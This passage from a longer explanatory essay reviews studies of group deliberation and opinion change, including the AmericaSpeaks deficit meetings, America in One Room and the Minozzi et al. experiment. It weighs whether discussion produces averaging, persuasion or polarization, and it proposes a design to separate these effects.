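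People usually choose whom they talk to, so friends who agree after a conversation may have agreed before it. A town meeting on the American budget deficit avoided this problem. On 26 June 2010 the organisation AmericaSpeaks brought people together in 19 cities and shuffled the cards that told them where to sit. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) analysed surveys from 2,793 participants at 339 tables, most with about ten seats. Participants spent the day reading balanced material and talking to one another with a trained moderator present. They rated six proposals before and after, such as raising taxes on the rich and slowing the growth of spending on pensions and health care.

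The more conservative the people a participant was seated with by chance, the more conservative the participant's own left–right position became relative to similar people at other tables. This held for liberals, moderates and conservatives. Among conservatives, the effect stayed about constant as their tables became more conservative, or if anything levelled off. It should have grown steeper if like-minded company were especially likely to make people extreme.

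Averaging opinions would produce a constant effect. Someone at 6 on a ten-point scale who gives half the weight to the others at the table would end at 5 if the others average 4, and at 7 if they average 8. Esterling and colleagues found the same pattern in data from a 2007 meeting on health care in California.

Their test for polarization is stricter than the usual one, though. A conservative table whose members all moved somewhat to the right would count as polarized in the classic experiments, but would fit their straight line. Most of their tables were also mixed, so few resembled the groups that polarized in Colorado. The result also depends on a statistical model that separates real change from noise in the answers. When they ran a simpler analysis of each proposal, the make-up of the table had a significant effect on only two of the six, and on neither after correcting for multiple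 tests.

They attribute the absence of polarization to the moderators, the balanced reading and the mixed tables. Other studies of organised deliberation have also found no polarization, including one of like-minded groups by Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä. This makes the explanation plausible, but the budget meeting had no tables without moderators for comparison.

People at the same table also moved together on particular proposals, by more than their left–right shifts could explain. Those who found the discussion informative tended to move towards policies that the other side favoured, with liberals becoming more supportive of spending cuts and conservatives of taxing the rich. This pattern could result from people averaging their opinions or from a good argument that everyone at the table heard.

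Westwood tried to identify which arguments changed people's opinions. In January 2004, 284 Americans took part in five one-hour online discussions, and he recorded who spoke to whom and how well they justified what they said. Well-justified arguments addressed to a particular person were the most consistent predictor of that person's change of opinion, ahead of gains in knowledge and drift towards the extremes. Nobody assigned the arguments at random, so participants who seemed open to persuasion may have attracted more of them. If the result is causal, the weight of a source in a conversation depends partly on whom the speaker is addressing, and members of the same group can combine the same arguments differently.

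A person who has to answer a friend's objection must deal with it before the next friend speaks, so the conversation also looks less like combining all the evidence at once. Randomizing who speaks first would help show whether listeners update as they go. If the order of speakers changed listeners' final opinions, they would probably be updating step by step. If it did not, they might be either averaging everything at the end or multiplying correctly as they went.

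### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They met in groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts between sessions. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) compared these voters with 844 people who answered the same survey questions at home.

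On 26 of the 47 proposals, Republicans and Democrats began far apart, with many on each side at the extreme. The two parties' averages moved significantly closer on 20 of these, while the control group hardly changed. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, also report that participants' dislike of the other party fell sharply. The table shows participants' average positions on the 26 proposals, from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

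| Issue | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

The overall average on immigration fell by more than a point, and the average on the economy rose by half a point. If people in each group had only moved towards one another with equal weights, the parties would have come closer but the overall averages would not have changed. Either some participants had much more influence than others, or the briefing papers, the experts and the arguments supplied evidence that the participants' opinions did not already reflect.

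Most of the change did not last. Ten months later, participants had kept 29 per cent of the shift on immigration, 16 per cent on foreign policy and 13 per cent on the economy. They had kept nearly all of a small shift on health care, but compared with the control group, the long-term effects seem to disappear. The effects of a weekend of intense discussion faded much as those of television advertisements do, though over months instead of days.

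Voting intentions, however, differed in October 2020, when participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues propose that the weekend made people more politically engaged. Participants were following the campaign more closely than the control group and knew more about who controlled Congress, although this knowledge had not increased by the end of the weekend. Even if they had forgotten most of the discussion, the news they sought out afterwards could have led them to a different verdict.

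The size of the gap in voting is hard to interpret because the two groups differed from the start. Participants were 0.33 points more liberal on average than the control group, and a smaller share of them had no education beyond high school. Dropout did not cause these differences, which stayed about the same in every survey. The researchers used the control group to predict how participants would vote, adjusting for such characteristics. The predictions were wrong mainly for participants near the middle of the scale, who chose Biden more often than predicted. This suggests that discussion had some effect, but it may not account for all of the 28-point gap.

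### Other people's views and other people's company

A friend at the table gives the resident evidence, but the resident may also not want to contradict the friend. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of the participants' answers matched the actors' wrong answer, and far fewer did when participants could write their answers down privately. Esterling and colleagues argue that their results do not reflect conformity, because participants filled in the final survey in private. Privacy makes it unlikely that people were merely hiding their disagreement, but they may still have persuaded themselves to agree over the course of the day.

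An experiment has to give the same information to people who do not talk in order to isolate what conversation adds. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues did this in 2017 with 402 constituents of two US senators, in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*. All had access to the same reading and videos on immigration reform. One group discussed them by text chat in moderated groups of two to nine. A second worked through the same questions and trade-offs alone, on screens that kept them from rushing. A control group could skip the material.

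Discussion raised scores on 41 questions about the experience and its effects by an average of 5.8 percentage points compared with the control group, and solitary reflection raised them by 3.3. Participants who had talked were more likely to say they had changed their minds (9 points above the control group, against 5 for those who had reflected alone). Those who had reflected alone scored higher on a factual quiz (7 points against 4), but the difference was not significant.

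People who think alone about balanced material therefore get much of the benefit of discussing it. However, the discussions took place at fixed times, so the people who turned up differed somewhat from the others, and Minozzi and colleagues corrected only for the differences they could measure. They also asked whether people felt they had changed their minds, not which way their views on immigration had moved, so the results cannot show whether people who discussed the material combined the evidence by a different rule.

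Even this design doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of learning what others think, because the people who reflected alone never saw the others' opinions. Other experiments, such as the one by Molleman and colleagues, show people their peers' estimates but include no discussion. Druckman and Nelson had no group that read both articles alone, so the mixed conversations may have had an effect only because they told each reader what the other article said. The following conditions would separate these possibilities if everyone gave a final opinion in private.

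| What participants do | What this adds to the row above |
|---|---|
| Read one article | |
| Read both articles alone | The other side's case |
| Read both, then see three other readers' opinions | Other people's verdicts |
| Read both, then watch a recording of those readers talking | Their arguments, with the order and repetition of real talk |
| Read both, then join such a conversation | Having to reply, and being seen to agree or disagree |

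If the framing effect disappeared in the second row, we could explain Druckman and Nelson's result without conversation. If it disappeared only in the last row, the explanation would have to include the effect of being with other people as well as the evidence, and neither of Sobkowicz's formulas has a term for that effect.
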